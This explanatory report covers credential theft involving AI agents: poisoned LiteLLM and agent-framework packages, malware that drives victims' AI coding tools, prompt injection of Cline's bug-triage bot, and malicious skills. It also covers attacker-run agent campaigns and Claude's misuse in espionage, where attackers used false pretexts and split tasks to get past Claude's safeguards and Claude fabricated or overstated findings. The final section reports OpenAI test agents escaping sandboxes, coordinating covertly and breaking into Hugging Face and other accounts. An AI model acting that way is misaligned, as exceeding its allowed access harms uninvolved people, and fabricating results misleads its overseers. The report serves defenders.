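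Many credentials still work years after they are found. Of the working credentials that GitGuardian found in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% a year later. Owners therefore cancelled roughly one in twelve of the remaining credentials during that year. At that pace, half of the credentials that still worked in January 2026 would still work in the early 2030s. Some of them pose little danger because they give access to nothing of value.

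An old key can also become more powerful without its owner doing anything. KPMG describes a three-person development team in Mexico whose Google Cloud key was stolen. In 48 hours, thieves ran up more than $82,000 in charges for Google's Gemini models, compared with the team's usual bill of $180 a month. According to KPMG, a default setting made the problem worse, because it could give old public keys for services such as Maps permission to use Gemini. A developer who published a Maps key years earlier, when it could do little harm, might have had no reason to check it again.

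### Stolen AI accounts

In the Mexican case, the thieves wanted access to the AI models. The security firm Sysdig calls this LLMjacking, the unauthorised use of someone else's paid access to language models, and dates the first published cases to mid-2024. Capable models are expensive to run, so stolen access to them is easy to sell.

Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security recorded about 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems and traced them to a commercial resale operation, according to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that criminals and state-backed groups were pooling many accounts behind one connection. It also warned that the theft of credentials through LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects applications to AI providers, could have exposed many more AI keys.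 By September, the group behind that theft was collecting credentials for AI tools and selling them to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, gives a fuller account based on cases that Mandiant handled. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that the victims were in North America, South America and Asia Pacific, and worked in finance, retail, technology and transport. Some attackers had found working credentials in public GitHub repositories. In several cases the attacker switched on the cloud provider's AI services, which the victim had never used, so even a company that has not adopted AI can receive a very large bill for it.

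Some victims' bills grew by more than $100,000 in a single day, and one attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. In another case, a resale service offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while one victim was left with almost $1 million in costs. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which attackers used exposed credentials in a resale service within minutes, so an owner who notices the exposure within hours may still be too late to prevent misuse.

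Consumer accounts are on sale too. Google's researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered at discounts of up to 97%, according to 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese summary of a Financial Times interview with John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the account. Part of the supply comes from malware that copies session tokens, the credentials that keep a browser signed in. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* examined one collection of stolen data, released on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and included thousands of session tokens that still worked. A thief can use these tokens to get into an account without a password or phone code. If the owner had connected the AI account to a mailbox or code repository,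 the thief might be able to reach those too.

Stolen access also harms people besides the victim who pays for it. Buyers get powerful models cheaply and under someone else's name, and Hultquist expects them to use this access for cheap automated attacks on others. Pooling also makes misuse harder for AI companies to spot, because many buyers' requests arrive mixed together. Banning a stolen account cuts off its rightful owner, while the buyer can move to another. Hultquist adds that thieves can hide most easily in an organisation that has just introduced AI, where a sudden jump in usage looks normal.

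## How do agents change attacks on open-source software?

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, copy and reuse. Developers build most agents from it, and a coding agent installs more of it whenever a task needs a library that the machine lacks. An attacker who publishes one malicious release under a trusted name can therefore reach many of the machines where people build and run agents.

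Installing one package usually installs others, because the installer also downloads the package's dependencies, and their dependencies, from the registry. If the developer has *pinned* a dependency, the installer takes exactly the version named. Otherwise it normally takes the newest version that the package's dependency list allows, so a company can end up running a malicious release minutes after it appears, although nobody there chose it or has heard of the project.

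### Poisoned releases of agent software

LiteLLM, which connects applications to many AI providers, is an attractive target. Organisations that use it typically store a key for each provider in it and send all their applications' requests through it. In March, LiteLLM (2026) reported a bug, unrelated to any attack, that could copy keys from those requests into logs. The servers that run LiteLLM often hold cloud and database credentials too. Other projects depend on it, so people can install it without noticing when they install an agent framework or an MCP server.

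On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. In its *Security Update*, LiteLLM wrote that it believed the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that ran in its build pipeline. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM suspected that they used stolen credentials to access its publishing account.

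The discovery was partly luck. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, researchers at a company called FutureSearch found the malware because a mistake in it crashed their system. Integrity360 says they found it 69 minutes after the first upload. But Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, so one of the two times may be wrong. The company advised anyone who had installed LiteLLM that day before 16:00 UTC, over five hours after the first upload, to check their systems.

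The number of victims is unknown. G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded the bad versions. G DATA sells antivirus software, and a download does not prove that anything was stolen. Organisations that ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the program with everything it needs, were not affected because that image fixes its dependencies at specific versions.

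LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stricter checks. In October an attacker still got past them, this time using a credential the company had given its own agents. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026) describes the sequence of events, based on LiteLLM's investigation.

1. On 27 May, someone accidentally published the master key to a platform on which LiteLLM runs coding agents. The company noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.
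2. On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token. The agents needed this token only to propose code changes. But it belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had narrowed its scope, so it gave control of every repository.
3. That evening the attacker used this access to steal the tokens of two engineers who could help to release new versions.
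4. On 21 October the attacker altered the release pipeline, started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

Approval normally required a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule earlier the same week to publish fixes more often.

The malicious version reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC. A researcher at the security firm Upwind reported it 27 minutes later, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23, after an hour and 44 minutes. The attacker also poisoned LiteLLM's container images on Docker Hub, another public registry, and they were not clean again until 14:20. Users of these images had been protected in March. LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline had built and signed the release, so checking signatures would not have helped much. Customers on its private enterprise release were unaffected.

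In hindsight, the several controls that LiteLLM described as independent on the day of the attack do not look very independent, because the agents' token helped the attacker defeat most of them. Nobody had to manipulate a model. The attacker could have done much less with a token limited to proposing changes in a few repositories.

Four weeks later, attackers poisoned agent-framework, the package that installs Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026), by the security company SafeDep, reports that the first malicious version appeared at 20:35 UTC on 17 November. SafeDep flagged it 22 minutes later, and PyPI stopped offering it. The attackers could still publish, and at 21:08 they uploaded a second version, which SafeDep flagged within four minutes. Both versions were gone by about 21:30, according to *Microsoft agent-framework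 Compromised* (Read, 2026), a report from the security firm Wiz.

The malware copied keys and passwords from the machine and tried to obtain new tokens for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The second version also requested identity tokens from GitHub's build service, which some companies' Azure accounts accept in place of a password. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports the security firm JFrog's finding that one of the token requests was malformed and could not have worked. The malware ran whenever the Python programming language started on an affected system. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) notes that people could therefore be exposed without using an AI agent.

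Probably only a few machines sent data to the attacker. The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 240 an hour, and the bad versions were available for less than an hour. Read found that the free public web service the attacker used to collect stolen data had captured at most 50 batches. The malware could send a new batch each time Python started, so one machine may have sent several. But a single batch from a build server could contain working credentials for a company's cloud.

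The attacker may have kept access after the malicious packages were removed. SafeDep found a PyPI account, created on the day of the attack, that could publish to agent-framework and five related projects. The account still had those rights the next day. PyPI does not publish who uploaded a file, so the account's role in the attack is suspected but not confirmed. Installing agent-framework also installs four of the five projects, and its last clean version did not pin them to specific versions. A developer who pinned agent-framework to that clean version could therefore still have received a malicious release of one of the four, although none had appeared by the day after the attack.

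Taylor (2026) of Microsoft wrote in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* on 25 November that the malicious code was only in the published packages, not in the project's repository. Microsoft had taken the repository offline as a precaution and had no date for its return. Taylor gave no cause for the breach. He advised anyone who had installed either version to replace every credential their machine could access and to rebuild the machine from a clean copy, because removing a package from PyPI does not delete copies already downloaded.

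### Malware that uses the victim's own agent

In August 2025, attackers used npm to publish malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building JavaScript software. The malware first searched developers' machines for credentials, which is common, but unusually it used the developers' own AI tools for some of the searching.

Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) dates the attack to mid-September and attributes it to phishing, but both details appear to be wrong. The Nx maintainers date the malicious releases to 26 August and trace the theft of their publishing token to a flaw in the project's build pipeline.

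When someone installed a poisoned version, a script checked the machine for command-line AI tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it started the tool with a prompt to search the disk and list files likely to contain credentials. The attackers wrote at least four versions of the prompt as they updated the packages. Paul McCarty, head of research at the security firm Safety, thinks they were trying to get around refusals and speed up the search. The AI tools' safeguards worked in some of his tests but not in others.

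The attack stole thousands of developer credentials, according to Okta. The malware published the stolen data under the victims' own GitHub accounts, in public repositories with "s1ngularity" in their names, so other attackers could read it too. npm removed the malicious versions within hours, and GitHub disabled the repositories the next day.

The AI tools may have contributed little to the attack, which Okta calls a turning point. The malware already ran with the developer's rights, so it could have read the same files itself, and many credentials are stored in files with well-known names that a few lines of ordinary code can find. Okta does not separate the credentials that the AI tools found from those that the script could have found alone. However, an AI tool lets an attacker search unfamiliar machines without writing code for each case. Its activity may also look normal to monitoring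 software, because developers use these tools to search files every day.

Attackers have since found a way to start an attack through the agent instead of an installed package. In June 2026 the security firm StepSecurity reported malicious files in repositories belonging to Microsoft's Azure project. Several AI coding tools read a project's settings and instruction files when a developer opens it, and the attackers had planted such files that led the tools to run credential-stealing malware. Another planted file made a popular code editor run the same malware, without involving AI, as soon as the developer opened the folder.

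Attackers planted those files using the account of a contributor whose credentials had already been used on 19 May to poison a Microsoft package on PyPI. StepSecurity concluded that either some of the stolen credentials had never been replaced or the attackers had stolen credentials from the same person again.

Stolen credentials also helped other attacks spread that spring. On 11 May, a self-spreading worm compromised more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including the package developers use to connect to the French AI company Mistral. The SANS Internet Storm Center cited press reports that, a week later, the attackers used credentials from that attack to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, a code editor extension for Nx. By the end of that week, several security vendors reported that the worm's source code was on GitHub and that copycats were already using it.

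### A bug report that led to a rogue release

Popular open-source projects receive more bug reports than their maintainers can read. Cline, an open-source coding agent, had an AI bot that automatically read, investigated and sorted each new report the project received on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in a report could steer the bot into running commands. The bot shared temporary storage with the build pipeline that held Cline's publishing credentials. An attacker who controlled the bot could therefore capture those credentials by tampering with files the pipeline would later use, even though the bot did not hold them itself. Khan published the flaw on 9 February 2026, after his private reports went unanswered. Cline removed the bot soon afterwards, but a publishing token that the flaw had exposed still worked.

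On 17 February somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm. The tool worked as before, but installing this version also installed OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent that many people choose to run. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times before the maintainers replaced it and cancelled the token.

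OpenClaw is not malware, so the direct damage was probably small. But the release could just as easily have delivered a credential stealer to developers who had given a coding agent access to their projects.

This is the clearest case of an agent making an attack possible. A human volunteer would very likely have ignored odd instructions in a bug report, and a conventional program that sorts reports by keyword could not have followed them. The bot could follow them, and it had permission to run commands, which it hardly needed for sorting reports. The attack is also a real example of the pipeline risk that Goel describes.

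### Skills and MCP servers from strangers

A skill is a bundle of instructions and code that an agent uses to do a specific task. A skill for preparing invoices might contain a page of plain English about tax rates and layouts, and a small program that produces the file. People download skills from public registries such as ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw users, and Vercel's skills.sh.

An attacker can more easily get an agent to follow malicious instructions in a skill than ones hidden in an email, because the user installed the skill so that the agent would follow it.

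Koi Security examined every skill on ClawHub in early February 2026 and found that nearly all of the malicious ones belonged to a single campaign. The instructions for that campaign's skills included first installing a supposedly required program, which stole credentials.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a slower method that Zenity Labs found on skills.sh. Attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless until they had a fair number of installs. Then the attackers added instructions for the agent to gather cloud keys, database credentials and other secrets and send them out. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that attackers had apparently reserved for later. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity identified, but copies remain on users' machines until the users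 delete them.

The antivirus company ESET did the broadest count, looking at skills in many public repositories in the first half of 2026. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports the results.

| Firm | Where it looked | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | ClawHub, 2,857 skills | Skills it judged malicious | 341 (12%) |
| ESET | Public repositories, 900,000 skills | Skills it judged suspicious | More than 25,000 (about 3%) |
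| ESET | The same | Skills it blocked as malicious | More than 3,000 (about 0.3%) |
| Zenity Labs | skills.sh | Installs of one family of skills | More than 1.7 million |

All three firms sell protection against such threats, and they counted different things. Koi's share of malicious skills is about 36 times ESET's. Both could be right, because Koi examined one young registry during a campaign, while ESET covered a much larger and more varied collection. Neither share measures a typical user's chance of installing something harmful, which depends on how popular the malicious skills are.

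Zenity's figure is the easiest to misread because it counts installs, and one person or automated build server can install the same skill many times. The count also includes installs made while the copies were still harmless. Zenity could not say how many people had lost anything, so TechRadar's headline about victims overstates the finding.

During the half-year, the number of skills ESET classed as suspicious rose from about 10,000 to more than 25,000, and the number it blocked rose from about 600 to more than 3,000. Some of that growth may simply reflect a growing supply of skills. The gap between the two categories also shows how hard skills are to classify. One set of tools ESET examined had genuine features for testing a company's defences but could also steal credentials and keep privileged access to the system, and a security tester might want some of those abilities too.

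An MCP server from an unknown developer carries a similar risk, since the agent's calls pass through it and it may hold the credentials for the service it connects to. In September 2025, Koi Security reported an npm package that posed as the MCP server of the email service Postmark. The package worked as expected for several releases, but a later one began secretly sending its developer a copy of every email agents sent through it.

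It is unclear how common such servers are. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* describes a four-month campaign that used lookalike servers to steal credentials. However, the entry is an AI-generated summary, and it also states that the underlying article reported no actual incident, so it is a reason to look further but weak evidence of harm.

### What agents add to an old problem

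In 1984 Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system, argued in a lecture that nobody can fully trust code they did not write themselves. Attackers exploited people's trust in others' code many times before coding agents existed. In 2018, for example, a stranger offered to take over a popular npm package from its tired maintainer, then used it to distribute code that stole cryptocurrency.

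Many of the attacks in 2025 and 2026 follow that pattern. The attackers of agent-framework gained publishing rights and uploaded a credential stealer that would also have worked in a package unrelated to agents, such as one for drawing charts. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) classes supply chain attacks as an old risk that agents make worse, as opposed to the new risks that come from an agent's ability to act on the user's machine.

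Agents make these attacks worse partly because they can install software without human review. An agent that needs a library can install it and carry on, which Vyskočil and colleagues count among the main benefits of coding agents. An agent can also ask for approval before each command, but they expect that most developers would eventually choose "allow all". This expectation is based on experience rather than measurement, though it matches the warning about consent screens in the Model Context Protocol's guidance.

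Letting agents install packages may remove little human review, since human developers rarely read the code of the packages they install, and installers were fetching dependencies of dependencies long before agents did. The bigger change may be how often packages are installed. In an invented example, 1,000 machines each install the newest version of a package once a week, at random times. A malicious release that is available for an hour would reach about six of them. If agents on the same machines set up a fresh environment every hour, it would reach nearly all 1,000. Removing a malicious release quickly therefore protects fewer people when agents install software around the clock.

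Attacks also move quickly now. The agent-framework attacker replaced a removed release within 33 minutes, though ordinary scripts can work that fast. Defenders have sped up as well, and SafeDep's scanner flagged the second release in four minutes. Scanning does not always work so well. In March, people found the LiteLLM malware because it crashed a computer, and a better-written version might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

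Plain-language payloads are newer. Many security scanners compare files with known malicious code or look for suspicious operations. A sentence that tells an agent to collect a project's settings files and send them for analysis contains neither, and a legitimate backup skill might include nearly the same sentence. An attacker can also reword it endlessly. But an agent does not follow instructions as reliably as a computer runs code, so the Nx attackers had to keep rewriting their prompt. Anyone who looks at a plain-language payload can also read it, whereas the conventional malware in the Azure repositories was a single scrambled line of more than 4.6 million characters.

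The cases at LiteLLM and Cline suggest that the most serious change is probably that maintainers who use agents to keep up with their work are adding new ways into the software that everyone else installs. Both projects had put an agent inside the process they use to produce software, and had given it more access than its job needed. In each case that access helped an attacker publish a release in the project's name. Users who download a project's software have no easy way to find out what access its agents have.

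Users have a fairly simple defence against poisoned releases, which is to have agents install only versions that are at least a day old. This would have avoided every release above with a known timeline, because PyPI and npm removed or replaced each of them in less than a day. The rule would delay urgent security fixes unless someone made exceptions for them. It would also do little against the copied skills on skills.sh, whose makers were willing to wait.

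## How do attackers use agents of their own to collect credentials?

In most of the attacks described so far, any agents involved belonged to the victims. Attackers can also run their own agents against other people's systems. Such an agent uses the same cycle of tool calls as an AI office assistant, but its tools scan networks and try passwords. Training it to resist prompt injection does not protect the people it attacks, because the harmful instructions come from its own user.

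Stealing credentials in bulk suits automation because much of the work is sorting. Many of the keys a thief finds no longer work, and the thief has to try each one to learn what it opens. The rewards have also grown. Average underground prices for AI account credentials more than doubled during the year, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

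On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report on how attackers used AI that spring. In one case, an intruder got into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, then used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials. According to the security news site CyberInsider, the campaign compromised thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

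The agents managed the scans, fixed errors and kept changing the internet addresses they worked from. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that they did the troubleshooting and address changes without an operator. A person broke into the cloud account, set up the agents with their instructions and launched the campaign. All of this took less than six hours, which Infosecurity Magazine counts from the break-in, so the figure excludes the time needed to get in.

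Conventional scanning programs can also test thousands of systems in an hour, but someone has to write them and fix them when a target responds unexpectedly. The agents probably saved the attacker mainly this labour. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers thought the case mattered because of the agents' speed and independence, and saw no new hacking technique in it.

Google's John Hultquist expects criminals to move towards attacks "faster than we can respond to", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). The stolen Drift tokens worked for at least 12 days. A six-hour campaign can run overnight, while a company's staff are at home.

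Google established less about who ran the campaign. SiliconANGLE describes the attacker only as "suspected" to be after money. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the campaign to TeamPCP, the group that poisoned LiteLLM in March. The other accounts don't name the attacker and discuss TeamPCP separately, so SecurityWeek may have conflated two parts of Google's report. Neither SiliconANGLE nor CyberInsider says how many organisations lost credentials, which countries they were in, or whether anyone used what the agents took.

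The accounts also differ on how far automation has gone. SiliconANGLE writes that Google had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider reports only that Google had not seen pipelines that find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) from start to finish. This narrower claim is less reassuring, since the six-hour campaign used existing techniques. It may also be out of date, since Google Threat Intelligence Group published a follow-up in November titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

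Google also found a separate server that someone had left exposed, containing a system for automated reconnaissance. The system soon became a working dashboard that could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. One careless company can account for hundreds of secrets, so this figure doesn't show how many victims there were.

### Attacking from somebody else's account

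Every internet request carries a return address, which the recipient can trace to a network. Defenders use this to block networks that have a bad reputation or that none of their customers use. Requests from a hijacked cloud account come from the network of a legitimate business or its cloud provider, so the target has little reason to distrust them. Blocking the whole provider could also cut off services the target needs. The agents in Google's case kept changing addresses, so blocking any single address would have achieved little.

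Suppose an attacker takes over the cloud account of a Dutch retailer, whose servers are in Ireland, and uses it to steal credentials from companies in Brazil and South Korea. The Korean company's logs show an Irish server that the Dutch retailer rents. Investigators need records from the retailer or the cloud provider to trace the attack further, and those records may lead only to another hijacked machine. The retailer may notice nothing until it receives a complaint or a large bill, and the provider might suspend the retailer's account over attacks the retailer didn't carry out.

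The retailer's security failure harms the companies in Brazil and South Korea, which never did business with the retailer and had no say in its security. Drift's victims had at least chosen to connect Drift to their systems and could have given it less access.

Attackers can also hide their use of AI. Unit 42 warns, based on an intrusion it studied, that attackers can run their operations through a victim's own AI services, where their traffic mixes with the company's normal use. Google suspects that a China-linked espionage group has run open-weight models, which anyone can download, inside hijacked cloud accounts. In that case, no AI company receives the prompts, so none can spot the misuse.

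### An espionage campaign run largely through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and blames a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks, calls the group's link to China only "likely".

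Human operators picked the targets. They got past Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked legitimate one at a time. Claude then looked for weaknesses, collected credentials, worked out which systems each credential opened, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. A person still had to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

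Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example from its report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. If a stage takes an agent three hours and a person ten minutes, one person can supervise 18 intrusions at once. A group once limited by its number of skilled hackers could therefore attack many more targets with the same staff.

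The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret. Cataloguing hundreds of services takes many more actions than choosing a target, so Claude could have done most of the work without being the main reason the campaign succeeded. Anthropic based its estimate on the volume, pace and pattern of requests, and it could see only what passed through Claude. If the attackers did other work by hand or with other tools, Claude's share was lower than estimated.

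Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is probably a smaller obstacle for someone stealing credentials in bulk, because a made-up password fails when an agent tries it. Spies seeking documents from one particular ministry have more to lose from a false lead.

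Outside researchers soon questioned the report. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others objected that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the attackers' addresses, that would let defenders look for the same group in their own logs. Anthropic also corrected its public summary, which first described thousands of requests per second and now describes thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, since its report recommends that security teams use AI for defence.

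Tentler's objection looks weaker now than in 2025. Models have become far more capable, and Google, a competitor of Anthropic, has described a campaign that ran with little supervision. Earlier, in May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a suspected China-linked attacker was using agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cyber security platform. The complaint about missing evidence is still valid, because nobody outside Anthropic can check the 80 to 90% estimate.

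### Are attacks rising, and is AI the cause?

These cases do not show how common such attacks are. Google's Mandiant found attackers misusing AI inside the systems they broke into in 2025, but it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. According to Google Cloud, the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures.

Official statements from late 2026 are more alarming. The table below sets out three: NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Japanese figures that Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (2026), and an FBI warning of 5 December that Newsweek covered.

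| Source | Period | What it reports | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC | Since September | "A marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks | Organisations in several sectors reported attacks that used agents |
| Japan's privacy regulator | 1 to 16 October | 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring | Observers think AI played a part in many of them |
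| FBI | Since at least October | AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide | The FBI's own assessment |

Only the Japanese entry contains a count, which works out at about 52 reports a day, nearly eight times the spring rate or more. But the regulator counted breaches whether or not they involved AI. A single break-in at a supplier with hundreds of customers could also produce hundreds of reports, as the Drift case suggests. So although the increase in reports is well measured, any estimate of AI's share of it is a guess.

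The reverse is true for the UK, where the NCSC ties the attacks to AI but "a marked rise" is its judgement rather than a measured figure. The agency's annual report three weeks earlier came with a somewhat different message, that AI was helping people find software flaws much faster but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using agents on old weaknesses instead of newly discovered ones. Some of the rise could also come from attackers who switched to agents for break-ins they would have tried anyway.

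Investigators often have only indirect evidence that an attacker used AI. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who planned to use a zero-day vulnerability in a mass attack. Google had high confidence that a model had helped find the vulnerability. The attackers' code was full of tutorial-style explanations and included a made-up severity score. A careful attacker would delete such traces, so some uses of AI go uncounted. A fast attack is weak evidence of AI use, because ordinary scripts are fast too.

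The NCSC said attacks using AI agents had become faster, cheaper, larger in scale and more persistent, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency put the lower cost down largely to freely available attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of AI access. It said the attackers were not exploiting any "new or novel" weaknesses, and their agents' tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker lacked.

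Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, writes that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold from which agents or people could continue the attack. One widely used set of attack software was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission.

Old techniques can do a lot of new harm when agents make them cheaper. In a hypothetical case, if breaking into a small firm costs an attacker $500 in labour and yields credentials worth $100, the attack loses money. If agents cut the cost to $20, the attack becomes profitable, even though the firm's defences are no worse. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blamed long-standing weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long".

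The judgement that nothing is novel applies to what attackers were using in autumn 2026, much of it built on cheap models. The criminals' zero-day in May was already an exception, although exploiting it required a valid password. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, warns that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation.

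## When have agents broken into outside systems without being told to?

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to, whereas the attacks described so far were all intended. The company took nine days to realise that its own agents were responsible.

### A test of hacking skill

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string known as a flag. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous activity so it could see the models' full ability. Its disclosure, published on 21 July, also describes the models as having "reduced cyber refusals" (OpenAI, 2026).

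Two models took part in the attack. One was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use with safeguards on. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the prototype, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

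OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they got past that isolation. It had also meant each agent to work alone, but they turned an internal store of software packages into a message board. Roughly 1,200 agents used it between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that found a password could post it for all the others, including ones that OpenAI had not yet started.

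### What the agents reached

On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, checked that they allowed changes to the owners' accounts, and posted them on the board. The agents then used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own code on 41 production workers, the server processes that handle users' datasets. OpenAI adds in its technical report of 26 August that the agents took full control of at least one production server and downloaded four private code repositories.

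They also collected keys to Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to its technical timeline, as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That averages nearly three actions a minute over four and a half days. The count includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, and it measures pace better than harm because a failed attempt counts as much as a successful theft.

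In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They also ran commands in an environment that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Modal confirmed that its platform had not been compromised. None of these account holders had any part in OpenAI's test.

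Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, confirmed that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. OpenAI later reported that the agents had taken a private 731-megabyte file from one user's account and copied other private data into public repositories, in one case after encrypting it. Much of what they took was test material for AI models, which is what they were looking for. The same access would have been just as useful to someone looking for trade secrets.

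### Two near misses in the software supply chain

On 13 July, the agents used a stolen key to change one of Hugging Face's private source repositories and open a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change into the project). The pull request was closed without a merge or a release. But opening it had started the project's build pipeline, which ran a small piece of the agents' code that sent a signal out over the network. This is the pipeline weakness that Goel described.

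The second near miss happened inside OpenAI. From 9 July, agents worked on replacing a trusted container image with one they controlled, and they managed to put the substitute into OpenAI's package store under the trusted name. They wanted the machine they had to attack in the test to start from an image that was easy to break into, but any other job at OpenAI that requested the image by that name could also have received the altered copy. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had downloaded or run it.

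Hugging Face checked its published packages and images and found them clean. It also found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, which many organisations download automatically. An agent with write access to 14 users' accounts could have changed anything those users had published. The agents had no use for such changes, and nothing in the public reports suggests that a safeguard prevented them.

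### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules.

| Date | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to stop |
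| 4 to 7 July | The agents' heavy use crashed the package store, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the agents' shared credential, and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected them and locked them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by unidentified AI agents | The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
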